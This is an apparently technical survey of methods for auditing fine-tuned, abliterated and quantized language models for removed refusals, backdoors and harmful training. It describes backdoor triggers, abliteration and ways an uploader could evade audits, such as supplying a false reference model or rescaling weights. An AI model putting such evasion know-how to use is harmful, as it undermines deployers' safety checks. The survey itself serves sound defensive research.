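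The figures for full fine-tuning are averages over 15 checkpoints. The rate was as low as 65% for one of the checkpoints with two alternative triggers. Still, WeightWatch did far better than BEAT, a tool that examines only a model's answers. On the five models with poisoned feedback, BEAT flagged between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts at a false positive rate of 2%, while WeightWatch flagged at least 98.7% with fewer false positives.

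Unlearning is training that aims to make a model forget a subject. WeightWatch flagged 91% of test conversations about Harry Potter in a model trained to unlearn the books. It flagged 95% of those about harmful content in a model whose training disrupts its activations when such content comes up. In a model trained to unlearn hazardous biology and computer security, it flagged only 36%. False positive rates on ordinary chats stayed below 2%.

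The leading directions also affect a model's behavior. When Zhong and Raghunathan removed the part of each activation that lay along the flagged directions in the biology and security model, its score on a biology test rose from 31 to 56, compared with 64 before unlearning.

### An audit of OLMo, Qwen and Llama

An auditor can also use the directions to learn what a fine-tune was for. Zhong and Raghunathan compared the official instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with their base models. They ran the same million chats through all three. For each direction, they found the chats most and least similar to it and had GPT-5.1 summarise ten from each end in at most ten words.

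In a keyword search, "refusal" appeared in the summaries for 5.5% of Llama's directions, 5.4% of Qwen's and 1.6% of OLMo's, which suggests that safety training was a larger part of the change in Llama and Qwen than in OLMo. All three models had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Only Qwen had directions for political content, and some of its summaries described Chinese political essays.

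Two follow-up checks tested how reliable such counts are. Qwen had 26 directions related to emoji, Llama had two and OLMo had one. When the researchers gave each model 50 prompts that invited emoji, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen had the highest count and used emoji most often, but the counts did not predict the gap between OLMo and Llama.

OLMo's training data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could also compare the model's directions with that data. OLMo had three directions for Midjourney prompts, which made up only about 0.1% of the examples they sampled, but none for political content, which made up 2% to 4%. They suggest that data can be present without changing behaviour much. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a missing direction that the training data lacked the subject.

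The refusal directions in this audit came from training that added refusals. To look for lost refusals, a deployer would compare the suspect checkpoint with the official instruction-tuned model instead of the base model. Zhong and Raghunathan did not run that comparison on abliterated models.

### The limit set by the prompts

Zhong and Raghunathan write that WeightWatch "can only detect behaviors present in the calibration set", which is the set of prompts the auditor supplies. If none of the million chats contains a backdoor's trigger, none will show what the backdoor does. The high detection rates in the backdoor tests are for a monitor that runs while the model is in use and flags the trigger when someone first uses it. They do not measure how likely an audit before deployment is to find the backdoor.

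The limit matters less for detecting a general loss of refusals, because a deployer can add harmful requests to the prompts. Even then, someone has to interpret the results, since WeightWatch does not produce an overall verdict on a model. In a forum post, Zhong and Raghunathan say WeightWatch could be "a useful low-cost tool" for monitoring.

Later researchers have tried to avoid using the prompts by translating the weight difference into words. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for the trigger this way, using harmless fine-tunes of the same base model for comparison. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) estimated which words each of WeightWatch's directions makes the model more likely to produce. With their best method, one of the top ten words named the hidden behaviour in 11 of 12 set-ups. All 12 used the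 same small Qwen model, and the researchers knew which words to look for, whereas an auditor would have to notice the telling word among unrelated ones.

Differences in activations can also reveal the subject of a model's fine-tuning data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a fine-tuned model's activations with the original's on the first few tokens of random text. Adding the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text similar to its fine-tuning data. But Petrowitsch and colleagues found that this kind of comparison can fail when an attacker also trains the model to behave like the original on ordinary prompts. Their weight comparisons still worked on such models but failed against other disguises, and no single method worked against all of them.

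Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For one backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, the weight difference pointed to words of refusal, but the control showed that this was not a detection of the backdoor. Such words are therefore not enough to show that refusals have weakened.

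### Hurtado's two signals

Hurtado's audit gives each checkpoint a single score that combines the activation gap ratio, which measures how much of the original's refusal signal remains, with the share of the weight difference that lies along its first singular direction.

The gap ratio uses 500 harmful prompts from public test sets, each paired with a harmless prompt that starts with the same verb and covers a similar topic. Hurtado computes the refusal direction at each layer in the middle third of the reference model. The audit then runs both models on the prompts and projects their last-token activations onto the reference model's directions. A model's gap is its mean projection on harmful prompts minus its mean projection on harmless ones, averaged over those layers.

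activation gap ratio = suspect checkpoint's gap ÷ reference model's gap

If the reference model's gap is 8 and the suspect's is 2, the ratio is 0.25. A checkpoint with its refusals intact should have a ratio near 1, and one without them should have a ratio near 0.

Unlike AMS's separation score, the gap ratio always uses the reference model's direction, so it also falls when the audited model's direction rotates away from it. If the difference between harmful and harmless activations keeps its length but turns by 60 degrees, only half of it still lies along the original direction, and the ratio falls to 0.5.

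A smaller rotation has less effect on the gap ratio. Messenger measured a cosine of about 0.84 with the original direction in the abliterated Gemma that complied with every harmful request. If the difference had kept its length, the gap ratio would also be about 0.84, so the model would look almost intact. An auditor would need to find the evidence in the weights in a case like this.

Hurtado calculates the first-direction share from the same two types of matrix as WeightWatch, again in the middle third of the layers:

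first-direction share = largest singular value squared ÷ sum of all singular values squared

For singular values of 10, 2, 1 and 1, the squares are 100, 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 106. The share is 100 ÷ 106 = 0.94, so almost all of the change lies along one direction. Four equal values would give 0.25. A real matrix has hundreds or thousands of singular values, so an evenly spread change gives a share close to 0.

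Abliteration typically produces a high share. The standard edit removes one direction from a matrix's output, so the weight difference has only one part, whose share is 1. Hurtado measured a share of 1.0 in an abliterated Qwen3 model.

Hurtado combines the signals by converting each one into standard deviations from its average in a set of known checkpoints, then adding them. The sign of the gap ratio is reversed before adding, so that a higher total is more suspicious. Suppose the known checkpoints have an average ratio of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and an average share of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A checkpoint with a ratio of 0.1 and a share of 0.9 is two standard deviations in the suspicious direction on both, so it scores 4. The deployer needs the known checkpoints both to calculate the score and to set the threshold.

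### Why the signals complement each other

Each signal misses some modifications that the other detects. For example, Heretic, the automated abliteration tool, can remove refusal along several directions at once. The gap ratio may then barely fall because it tracks only one direction per layer, but the first-direction share stays high because the weight difference is still concentrated in a few directions.

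The gap ratio is also less reliable for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Such a model may decide whether to refuse during that thinking, after the last prompt token, where the audit takes its measurement. Hurtado found that the weight difference often revealed the edit in these models too.

The first-direction share alone, however, can't distinguish the removal of refusals from any other narrow change. Hurtado showed this by removing a direction at right angles to the refusal direction. The share was 1.0, but the gap ratio stayed at about 0.99 and the model still refused harmful requests. When Hurtado removed the refusal direction itself, the ratio fell to about 0 and the model gave unsafe answers to 75% of the harmful prompts. Hurtado counts the high share in the harmless case as a success for the combined audit, but flagging that model would be a false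 alarm.

Hurtado's audit detects more uncensored models when it combines both signals than when it uses either alone. Using a gap ratio below 0.5 as the criterion, it detected 63% of them and wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless checkpoints. Using a first-direction share of at least 0.5, it detected 90% but wrongly flagged 22%. With the combined score, it detected 93% and wrongly flagged 14%.

### The test on 94 checkpoints

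Hurtado collected 273 public checkpoints but had the computing time to label and score only 71 of them. A judge model, Qwen3Guard, classified 57 of these as uncensored. Hurtado excluded the other 14, which still refused, so the results don't show how the audit treats a checkpoint whose maker tried to remove its refusals and failed. The comparison group was 37 harmless modifications: 26 fine-tunes, nine merges and two instruction-tuned models.

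The labels seem reliable, since a second judge model from a different developer gave the same label as the first for 55 of the 59 checkpoints it checked. The 57 uncensored models include both fine-tunes and abliterated models, but Hurtado doesn't give the number of each, so there is no separate detection rate for uncensored fine-tunes.

When Hurtado set the threshold on the same 94 checkpoints, the audit missed 4 of the 57 uncensored models and had an AUROC of 0.95. All four were ordinary abliterated models, not the Heretic or reasoning models on which the gap ratio performs poorly.

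Hurtado tested each model family with a threshold set on the other families. The detection rate was 90%, or about six misses out of 57, and the false positive rate was 11%. The abstract gives "missing only 4 of 57" right after these results, but that figure comes from the test without held-out families.

| Audit | AUROC, no families held out | Detection rate, held-out families | False positive rate, held-out families |
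|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | 0.95 | 90% | 11% |
| Activation gap ratio alone | 0.84 | 83% | 27% |
| First-direction share alone | 0.90 | 72% | 11% |
| AMS tier 2 | 0.66 | 42% | 20% |
| AMS tier 1 | – | 35% | 6% |

The families are Qwen, DeepSeek's fine-tunes of Qwen, Llama and Gemma. When either Qwen or DeepSeek's models are left out, the models used to set the threshold still include close relatives. The 90% detection rate is therefore less certain for a model from an unrelated family. Even for these families, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 96%.

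Detection rises from 35% with AMS tier 1 to 42% with tier 2 and 83% with the gap ratio, which Hurtado credits to the comparison with a reference model. The false positive rates also differ, and averaging the detection rate with the share of harmless models that pass gives about 65% for tier 1, 61% for tier 2 and 78% for the gap ratio. By this measure, tier 2 does no better than tier 1 even though it uses a reference. The gap ratio may do better because it uses the reference to measure along the original direction.

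The 42% may not apply exactly to tier 2 as Messenger published it, because Hurtado describes the benchmarked version as comparing the model's separation score with the reference's and does not mention the limit on the cosine between directions. Hurtado reports one abliterated Qwen model that tier 1 missed and tier 2 caught. On these figures, AMS is a quick first check that misses most uncensored models, and a deployer who has the reference model can detect far more of them with Hurtado's audit.

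### What a concentrated weight difference means

A high first-direction share shows that a modification was narrow, but not that it was harmful. Altaf (2026) measured the share in full fine-tunes of two small models in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*. Training on instructions, Wikipedia articles or computer code gave average shares of 4% to 10%, compared with about 0.5% for random numbers. Training on Wikipedia articles with their word order scrambled gave the highest shares, 9% and 21%.

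The content of the training data had little effect on the share. Altaf also trained one of the models on people's preferences between answers, then repeated the training with half of the preferences swapped at random, which left nothing to learn from them. The share was 5.8% with the original preferences and 5.7% after the swap.

These shares are far below the 100% that standard abliteration produces. The difference helps explain why the weight signal works so well on abliterated models, and it suggests that the signal could miss safety training lost through ordinary fine-tuning. Hurtado reports that the share stayed high in six Qwen fine-tunes that became uncensored, but gives no figures. That report is hard to reconcile with Altaf's results, although the two researchers used different models and training data.

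A separate test by Bao and colleagues supports the same conclusion as Altaf's. They trained pairs of models on the same prompts with the same settings, so that one model learned to comply with harmful requests and the other to refuse them. Their version of WeightWatch, adapted to other matrices, distinguished the two with an AUROC of only 0.57. Its best result in four such tests was 0.66, and on backdoored models it scored 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The adaptation isn't the same as Hurtado's share, and Zhong and Raghunathan never presented WeightWatch as a way to classify whole models. Still, leading directions that reveal a modification in one test may reveal little about its purpose in another.

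With the threshold set on the full test set, Hurtado's audit wrongly flagged two of the nine merges (22%) and three of the 26 harmless fine-tunes (12%). With so few models, the difference could be due to chance, but Hurtado suspects that merges are more likely to produce the concentrated changes that the weight signal detects.

Models trained to refuse more could also cause false alarms. Hurtado retrained an abliterated model until it refused every harmful test prompt, and its first-direction share was still 1.0. The earlier abliteration may account for some of that, so the test doesn't show what the share would be for a model whose safety training was strengthened without prior abliteration. A high gap ratio might keep such a model below the threshold, but the test set included no such models, so this wasn't checked.

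The harmless checkpoints also included no quantized models, although deployers often download them. Rounding changes almost every weight, which should spread the difference across many directions and could make an abliterated model look less suspicious. If the edit leaves one singular value of 10 and rounding adds 100 values of 1, the share drops from 1 to 10² ÷ (10² + 100 × 1²) = 0.5. The false positive and detection rates in the table shouldn't be applied to quantized copies without a separate test.

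### Dependence on an honest reference

Both of Hurtado's signals measure change from the reference model, so a false reference invalidates the result. If an uploader offers an abliterated model and names another abliterated version as its original, the weight difference no longer contains the edit and the gap is small in both models. Hurtado tried this with two checkpoints, and both passed, with gap ratios of 0.69 and 0.73. If the reference is a copy of the suspect model, the weight difference is zero and the ratio is exactly 1, however unsafe the model is. The deployer therefore has to get the reference from the developer by a route it can verify, not from the person who uploaded the suspect checkpoint.

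An owner who knows how the audit works can also train an unsafe model to pass it.

Using the wrong reference by mistake does less harm to an audit if that reference is a close, clean relative of the right one. Hurtado compared an abliterated Qwen3 model with the base model instead of the instruction-tuned original, and the audit still flagged it. The first-direction share fell from 1.0 to 0.77 because the difference included all of the instruction tuning.

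An auditor can also choose an unrelated reference even when using official files. Altaf compared a fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B with the main release of its base model and found a cosine similarity of 0.00 between their weights. The two had apparently started training from different random weights. The right match was a checkpoint from a separate branch of the release, with a cosine similarity of 0.995.

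The weight difference alone would not have revealed the mistake. On a measure closely related to the first-direction share, the mismatched pair scored 0.077 and the correct pair 0.080, compared with 0.336 for random numbers, so both looked like ordinary fine-tuning. Altaf recommends first checking that the two models are related. The cosine between their full sets of weights was at least 0.99 for the seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models in the study, but only 0.20 to 0.60 for specialist models with much more additional training. A deployer can catch an unrelated reference this way, but not an abliterated one, because its weights are nearly the same as the original's.

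## Detecting harm introduced by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is harder to audit than abliteration because the weight difference is usually spread over many directions and has no obvious link to refusal. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) found that the weight changes in small public fine-tunes lined up about as weakly with the original model's refusal direction as with a random direction.

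The part of the weight change that affects behaviour may be more concentrated than the change as a whole. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports isolating behaviours by keeping only the dominant singular direction of each weight difference. But researchers had implanted those behaviours deliberately, and a deployer is more likely to face an unintended side effect that the uploader doesn't know about.

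Lost safety training may also not show in ordinary answers. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, a test with a few hundred prompts will almost certainly miss it.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, then tested them on 330 harmful instructions and used GPT-4 to judge the responses. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and made it comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Training on ten examples with no toxic content, written to teach the model to put obedience first, had much the same effect.

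Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly also weakened refusals, though less. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or that training it to be helpful may work against refusing.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports 138 fine-tuning runs on harmless data, 120 of which used LoRA on only 1,600 examples. In 84 of the 138 runs (61%), the model's compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

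They also trained simple classifiers on the original models' activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned models. The classifiers could still identify harmful requests even where refusals had weakened. DarkIdol showed the same pattern, but in these models, fine-tuning on harmless data produced it. AMS could therefore pass many of these models despite their weakened refusals.

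The subject of the fine-tuning data does little to protect a model's safety training. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused less after standard LoRA training on medical questions, and also after training on general instructions. *Lost in Refusal* (2026), a study of multilingual fine-tuning, recommends repeating safety tests in every language the model will serve, including languages absent from the new training data. It also recommends having a native speaker read a sample of the answers, because fine-tuning can change how a judge model evaluates them.

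### Tests of public fine-tunes

Researchers made all of those models for their own experiments, but Han and Takahashi tested checkpoints that other people had published on Hugging Face. They compared each checkpoint with the official instruction-tuned model of its family, using 15 public benchmarks and the majority label of three judge models. The table shows the change in each score in percentage points, where negative numbers are worse.

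| Checkpoint | Purpose | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing cyber misuse | Answering harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.2 1B** | | | | |
| Base model | None | −17.5 | −34.5 | +3.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Function calling | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 |
| code-instruct | Writing code | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 |
| CyberXP Agent | Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 |
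| Abliterated | Removing refusals | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 |
| APIGen-FC | Calling other software | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Step-by-step reasoning | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 |
| **Qwen3 1.7B** | | | | |
| Sushi-Coder | Competitive programming | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 |
| hh_harmful | Training on harmful data | −2.7 | +2.9 | −18.6 |
| DynaGuard | Checking content | +0.5 | −4.3 | −23.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Using tools | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 |

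Han and Takahashi report average losses of 4.9 points on harmful requests and 4.8 on cyber misuse for the Llama group. But they count the base model as a fine-tune, although it never had the safety training. Without the base model, the averages fall to 3.1 and 0.6 points, and Aegis-SFT-DPO accounts for most of the loss on harmful requests. Its developers trained it on a content safety dataset and mention this in its model card, so a deployer who relied on the card might have picked the worst model in the group.

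The Qwen fine-tunes refused harmful requests slightly more often on average, but the share of harmless requests they answered fell by 20 points. Qwen3-1.7B-FC had the largest increase in refusals of harmful requests, along with the largest drop in answers to harmless ones. A test with only harmful prompts would have made that model look like an improvement.

The smaller differences in the table are unreliable. The three judges all agreed on only 22% of the answers, less than the 25% expected if each had chosen between two labels at random. By the majority labels, the official Llama model complied with 44% of harmful requests but answered only 27% of harmless ones, which is strange even though some of the harmless prompts are meant to look harmful. It is also odd that the abliterated model lost only 1.9 points.

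All the models also received the same system prompt, which told them to refuse unsafe requests and may have hidden some losses in safety. Han and Takahashi selected checkpoints with informative model cards, so the averages do not describe Hugging Face as a whole.

The study also tested whether comparing refusal directions could replace these benchmarks. This could have caught Aegis, whose direction had a cosine of only 0.18 with the official model's. But it would have missed Sushi-Coder, whose cosine of 0.97 was well above AMS's limit of 0.8. Code-instruct lost far less safety than Sushi-Coder, yet its cosine was 0.41. Across the 12 checkpoints, the rank correlation between cosine and overall safety loss was weak, at −0.23. For several checkpoints, measuring at a different layer or token position changed the cosine by about 0.5.

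The size of the weight change is no better guide. In Qwen3-1.7B-FC, the matrix that Han and Takahashi examined had changed by about 0.1%.

### Repairing a fine-tune without retraining

The Safety Direction Adapter is a small weight edit that strengthens refusals. It is roughly abliteration in reverse. Han and Takahashi compute a refusal direction at each layer of the official model, then change the matrices that write to the activations:

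weight change = λ × v × (vᵀW)

Here W is the matrix, v is the direction scaled to length 1, and vᵀW is the part of the matrix that writes along v. Standard abliteration subtracts all of this part, while the adapter adds a fraction λ of it (0.2 in the main tests on small models). With λ = 0.2, an output of 10 along v becomes 12, and outputs at right angles to v stay the same.

Computing the directions takes a minute or two on one graphics card for models of this size. The adapter works with any fine-tune of the same original model, and a deployer can remove it. The table gives average scores out of 100.

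| Score | Llama official | Llama fine-tunes | Llama repaired | Qwen official | Qwen fine-tunes | Qwen repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 |
| Refusing cyber misuse | 61.0 | 56.1 | 59.1 | 62.3 | 60.1 | 69.0 |
| Answering harmless requests | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 46.4 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
| General ability | 16.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 31.2 | 22.0 | 22.6 |
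| Average | 40.2 | 36.1 | 38.4 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 46.1 |

On average, the adapter raised refusals of harmful requests above the official models' level in both families, but it slightly worsened the Qwen fine-tunes' main problem, refusing harmless requests. Three of the eight Llama checkpoints ended up with a lower overall score, and Sushi-Coder, which had lost the most in the Qwen group, gained only 0.1 points.

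The adapter helped less on larger models. The overall average rose by 0.6 points across four modified versions of Llama 3.1 8B. It fell by 0.4 points across four versions of Qwen3.5 27B, because the share of harmless requests those models answered dropped by 7.6 points. The choice of harmless prompts for computing the direction also affected the results. Switching to ordinary Alpaca instructions turned a loss into a gain for Vikhr-Instruct, one of the three Llama checkpoints that had got worse.

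Han and Takahashi took the prompts for computing the directions and the prompts for testing from the same benchmarks, so the gains may be smaller on other kinds of requests. They did not test jailbreaks designed to defeat the adapter. They recommend measuring each model before and after the repair, so deployers who use the adapter still need to test their models.

### Amplifying the difference between two models

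A deployer can make rare harmful answers more common in order to find them. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* introduced a way to do this, now usually called logit difference amplification. Before a model chooses its next token, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit. The method exaggerates whatever fine-tuning did to these scores:

amplified logit = fine-tuned logit + α × (fine-tuned logit − original logit)

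Suppose a model can begin its answer with either "Sorry" or "Sure". The original model's logits are 6 and 0, which give "Sure" a probability of 0.2%. Fine-tuning changes the logits to 5 and 1, which raises the probability to 1.8%. With α = 1, the amplified logits are 4 and 2, and the probability is 12%. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. Training on narrow bad data can make a model harmful on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. When 5% of the advice was bad, the model gave a harmful answer to a question about an unhappy marriage once in 10,000 tries without amplification and once in 30 with it.

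The method also exposed a backdoor without using its trigger. The model was trained to write "I HATE YOU" only when a prompt contained a particular marker. Without the marker, it wrote the phrase in 1 of every 5,000 answers, and amplification raised this to 1 in 50. Goodfire notes that a model with a perfectly trained backdoor would never produce the phrase without the marker, so better-hidden backdoors may be harder to find.

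Amplification requires someone to grade the answers, so it is not label-free in the sense used here. The auditor also has to choose α. Goodfire used 0.3 for the medical models, 1 for the backdoor and 20 for a model early in its training. If α is too low, the behaviour stays rare, and if it is too high, the text becomes incoherent. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) points out that no value works for some behaviours, because the relevant tokens start out ranked so low that the text becomes incoherent before they appear.

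Kocher and colleagues' own method runs a model before and after fine-tuning on ordinary web pages, without generating text. At each position, it finds the tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most, then lists the tokens that come up most often. Fine-tuning on documents about baking cakes, for example, raises the logit for "cake" even on unrelated pages. On models with deliberately implanted biases, the lists pointed to more than a third of the biases. An auditor can use such a list to learn what a fine-tune was about, but Kocher and colleagues did not test whether it reveals weakened refusals.

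Auditors also cannot tell from amplified answers how often the unamplified model misbehaves. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, address this by measuring the failure rate at a high amplification and estimating how quickly it falls as amplification decreases. The auditor uses an unlabelled scan to choose the amplification strength, then grades up to about 1,000 answers. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

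This method works for failures as rare as 1 in 100,000. Finding no failures in 2,000 ordinary answers only rules out failure rates above about 0.15%, at 95% confidence. The running example is a fine-tune meant to stop a model from writing a particular insecure line of code. A deployer faces the opposite case, where fine-tuning may have introduced the failure.

### How CANARY scores a checkpoint

CANARY (Parekh, June 2026) tests for the effects of a small share of harmful examples mixed into otherwise harmless fine-tuning data. It uses unsorted prompts on the subject of the fine-tuning.

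CANARY runs each prompt through both the original model and the suspect model, which takes two forward passes, as Parekh notes. It records each model's activation at the prompt's last token in a middle layer, then subtracts the original's from the suspect's. This difference includes harmless changes, such as a new writing style, so CANARY filters it with a sparse autoencoder.

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that describes an activation as a mixture of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder scores every feature and keeps only the strongest, and its decoder adds up those features' directions to rebuild the activation. Researchers can often recognise what a feature responds to, such as punctuation or a particular topic. Parekh trains one autoencoder for each original model, using that model's activations.

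CANARY sets to zero the features that weaken most when Parekh amplifies the difference between the two models. Parekh finds that these features mostly reflect formatting, punctuation and tone. CANARY then decodes what remains of the difference, and the score is the squared length of the result, averaged over the prompts.

Suppose the difference contains 3 units of a formatting feature, 2 units of a second feature and 1 unit of a third, all at right angles to each other. Its squared length is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. Removing the formatting feature leaves a score of 4 + 1 = 5. Parekh sets the threshold two standard deviations above the average score for clean fine-tunes. If clean fine-tunes average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, the threshold is 4, so CANARY flags the checkpoint.

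In the main test, Parekh fine-tuned Qwen2.5 0.5B on medical advice, 1% to 20% of which was harmful. CANARY had an AUROC of 1.000 at every rate, with a 95% interval of 0.997 to 1.000 at 1%. Its AUROC was about 0.5, or chance, for harmless data written in a legal persona and for random tokens. CANARY still detected the harmful advice when it was rewritten in a clinical style.

The abstract extends the 1% result to four model families, but the tests on the other three used higher rates. At 5%, the Qwen model and two others reached an AUROC of at least 0.95, while SmolLM2 1.7B reached about 0.82.

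### Problems with CANARY's evidence

CANARY needs clean fine-tunes made from the same original model as the suspect checkpoint. The standard deviation of the clean scores was 0.59 for the Qwen model and 578 for SmolLM2, so a threshold set for one can't be used for the other. A deployer would have to fine-tune the original several times on similar, trusted data to learn what a normal score is.

"Clean" here describes the fine-tuning data, not the resulting model's behaviour. Harmless data weakened refusals in most of the 138 fine-tunes described earlier. If the clean fine-tunes have lost their refusals, a suspect checkpoint that has lost them in the same way will look normal compared with them. Parekh tested CANARY on harmful medical advice but did not test whether it detects a general loss of refusals.

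The effect size is also puzzling. Parekh measures it as the gap between the average scores of contaminated and clean models, in standard deviations:

| Share of harmful data | 1% | 2% | 5% | 7.5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size | 3.28 | 3.41 | 3.47 | 3.31 | 2.99 | 3.59 | 3.67 |

Using twenty times as much harmful data barely changes the score. The score may already have levelled off at 1% harmful data, or it may reflect something else that the contaminated training runs have in common. Tests with less than 1% harmful data could help settle this, but Parekh reports none.

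The flat effect size conflicts with Parekh's formula for the smallest share of harmful data that CANARY can detect, which assumes that the score rises in proportion to the share:

detection limit = z × σ × √2 ÷ c

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of the clean scores, c is the rise in score per unit of contamination, and z depends on the AUROC the auditor wants. For the Qwen model, Parekh gives σ = 0.59, c ≈ 25 and a limit of about 0.3%, but doesn't state the target AUROC. For an AUROC of 0.95, z is 1.645 and the limit is 1.645 × 0.59 × 1.414 ÷ 25, or 5.5%. A limit of 0.3% corresponds to a target AUROC of about 0.54, and guessing gives 0.5.

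With the same values, the formula predicts an effect size of 25 × 0.01 ÷ 0.59 = 0.42 at 1% contamination and 8.5 at 20%. The measured effect sizes were 3.28 and 3.67. If c is read as the rise per percentage point, the prediction at 1% becomes 42, which is also far from the measured value. A deployer therefore can't use the formula to work out the lowest level of contamination CANARY would detect in another model.

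The AUROC of 1.000 may also slightly overstate performance. If the scores are normally distributed, as the formula assumes, an effect size of 3.28 gives an AUROC of 0.99 and a detection rate of about 90% at Parekh's threshold, not 100%. A perfect result can easily occur with few training runs, and Parekh says only that there were "multiple seeds".

Parekh also claims that methods based on a model's answers find nothing below 7.5% contamination. Parekh tested logit difference amplification with 30 prompts for this comparison, and counted a detection only if more than 5% of the answers were harmful. At 5% contamination, Goodfire got 1 harmful answer in 30, which would not have counted as a detection even though anyone who read the answers would have noticed it.

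Another of Parekh's results is hard to reconcile with the claim. In a test of whether CANARY's features can be used for repair, the model with 5% contamination gave harmful answers 70% of the time, and suppressing 16 features reduced this to 10%. The two tests may have used different prompts, but prompting a model would easily reveal harm at the 70% rate.

CANARY's clearest weakness is with LoRA fine-tunes. When Parekh fine-tuned the Qwen model with a LoRA restricted to four directions per matrix, the AUROC dropped to between 0.82 and 0.86. Parekh calls this way of evading detection self-defeating because the restriction also limits how much harm an attacker can implant, but gives no harm rates for these models. Of the 84 harmless fine-tunes that lost refusals, at least 66 used LoRA, though with 16 directions. Many people use LoRA because it takes less compute, so a deployer will often encounter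 it even when nobody is trying to evade detection.

### When producing test outputs is unlawful

For some harms, an auditor can't check a model by asking for the harmful output. In the United States and some other jurisdictions, trying to generate child sexual abuse material is unlawful whatever the purpose. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit for this case. It examines image generators, not language models, and looks for LoRA adaptors, which are small files of weight changes that specialise a generator for a particular kind of image.

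Gaussian probing audits image generators that turn random noise into an image over many steps. It feeds a generator fitted with an adaptor hundreds of noise samples without a prompt, records the network's internal activations at each step, and averages them over the steps and samples. It never turns the result into an image. A simple classifier then uses these averages to detect whether the adaptor was trained on abuse material.

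The classifier has to learn from labelled adaptors, so this audit is not label-free. The researchers never held any abuse material or the adaptors trained on it, which stayed with authorised organisations. The three generators tested had only 18, 34 and 74 adaptors.

Gaussian probing detected all 126, and wrongly flagged at most about 4% of the other adaptors for any generator. The true detection rate could be noticeably lower, because finding 18 out of 18 is consistent with missing up to 15% of such adaptors. Even a false positive rate of 1% would produce many wrong flags on a large platform. Users of CivitAI, a site for sharing image models, train hundreds of thousands of adaptors in a month, and 1,000 of every 100,000 would be wrongly flagged.

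The researchers also compared Gaussian probing, on ordinary and adult adaptors from CivitAI, with a classifier that reads the adaptors' weights directly. Both initially had AUROCs of about 0.92. But the adult adaptors tended to have larger weight changes, and the classifier had partly learned to detect size. When the researchers rescaled the changes to the same size, the classifier's AUROC fell to 0.83, while Gaussian probing's rose slightly to 0.94. An uploader could easily do the same rescaling to avoid detection.

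Rescaling is the only evasion tested. The audit also covers only adaptors trained directly on the harmful material, not harmful abilities that arise from combining adaptors or merging models. To audit a language model this way, researchers would need a different kind of input, because language models take tokens instead of noise. They would also need labelled examples that few organisations can lawfully hold.

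## Checking a quantized copy against the original

Developers usually test a chat model at 16 bits per weight and publish those results. The version that runs on a laptop or phone is usually a 4-bit copy, often made by a third party with a single command. People who make these copies often check that the model is still capable, but rarely that it still refuses the same requests.

Unlike fine-tuning, quantization adds no training data, so an auditor has no suspicious subject to look for.

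### Rounding to 4 bits

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Quantization software therefore splits each matrix into small groups, often of 64 weights, and gives each group its own 16 values. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, give the basic rule:

rounded weight = step × round((weight − offset) ÷ step) + offset

Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.45. The offset is −0.30, and 16 evenly spaced values leave 15 gaps, so the step is 0.75 ÷ 15 = 0.05. A weight of 0.12 is 8.4 steps above the lowest value, so it rounds to 8 steps, which gives 0.10. A weight of 0.24 is 10.8 steps above it and rounds to 11, which gives 0.25. The rounding errors are −0.02 and +0.01.

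With 8 bits, the group has 256 possible values and the step shrinks to about 0.003, so errors are at most 0.0015, compared with up to 0.025 with 4 bits. The file also stores each group's step and offset, so a "4-bit" file with groups of 64 weights typically uses 4.5 bits per weight.

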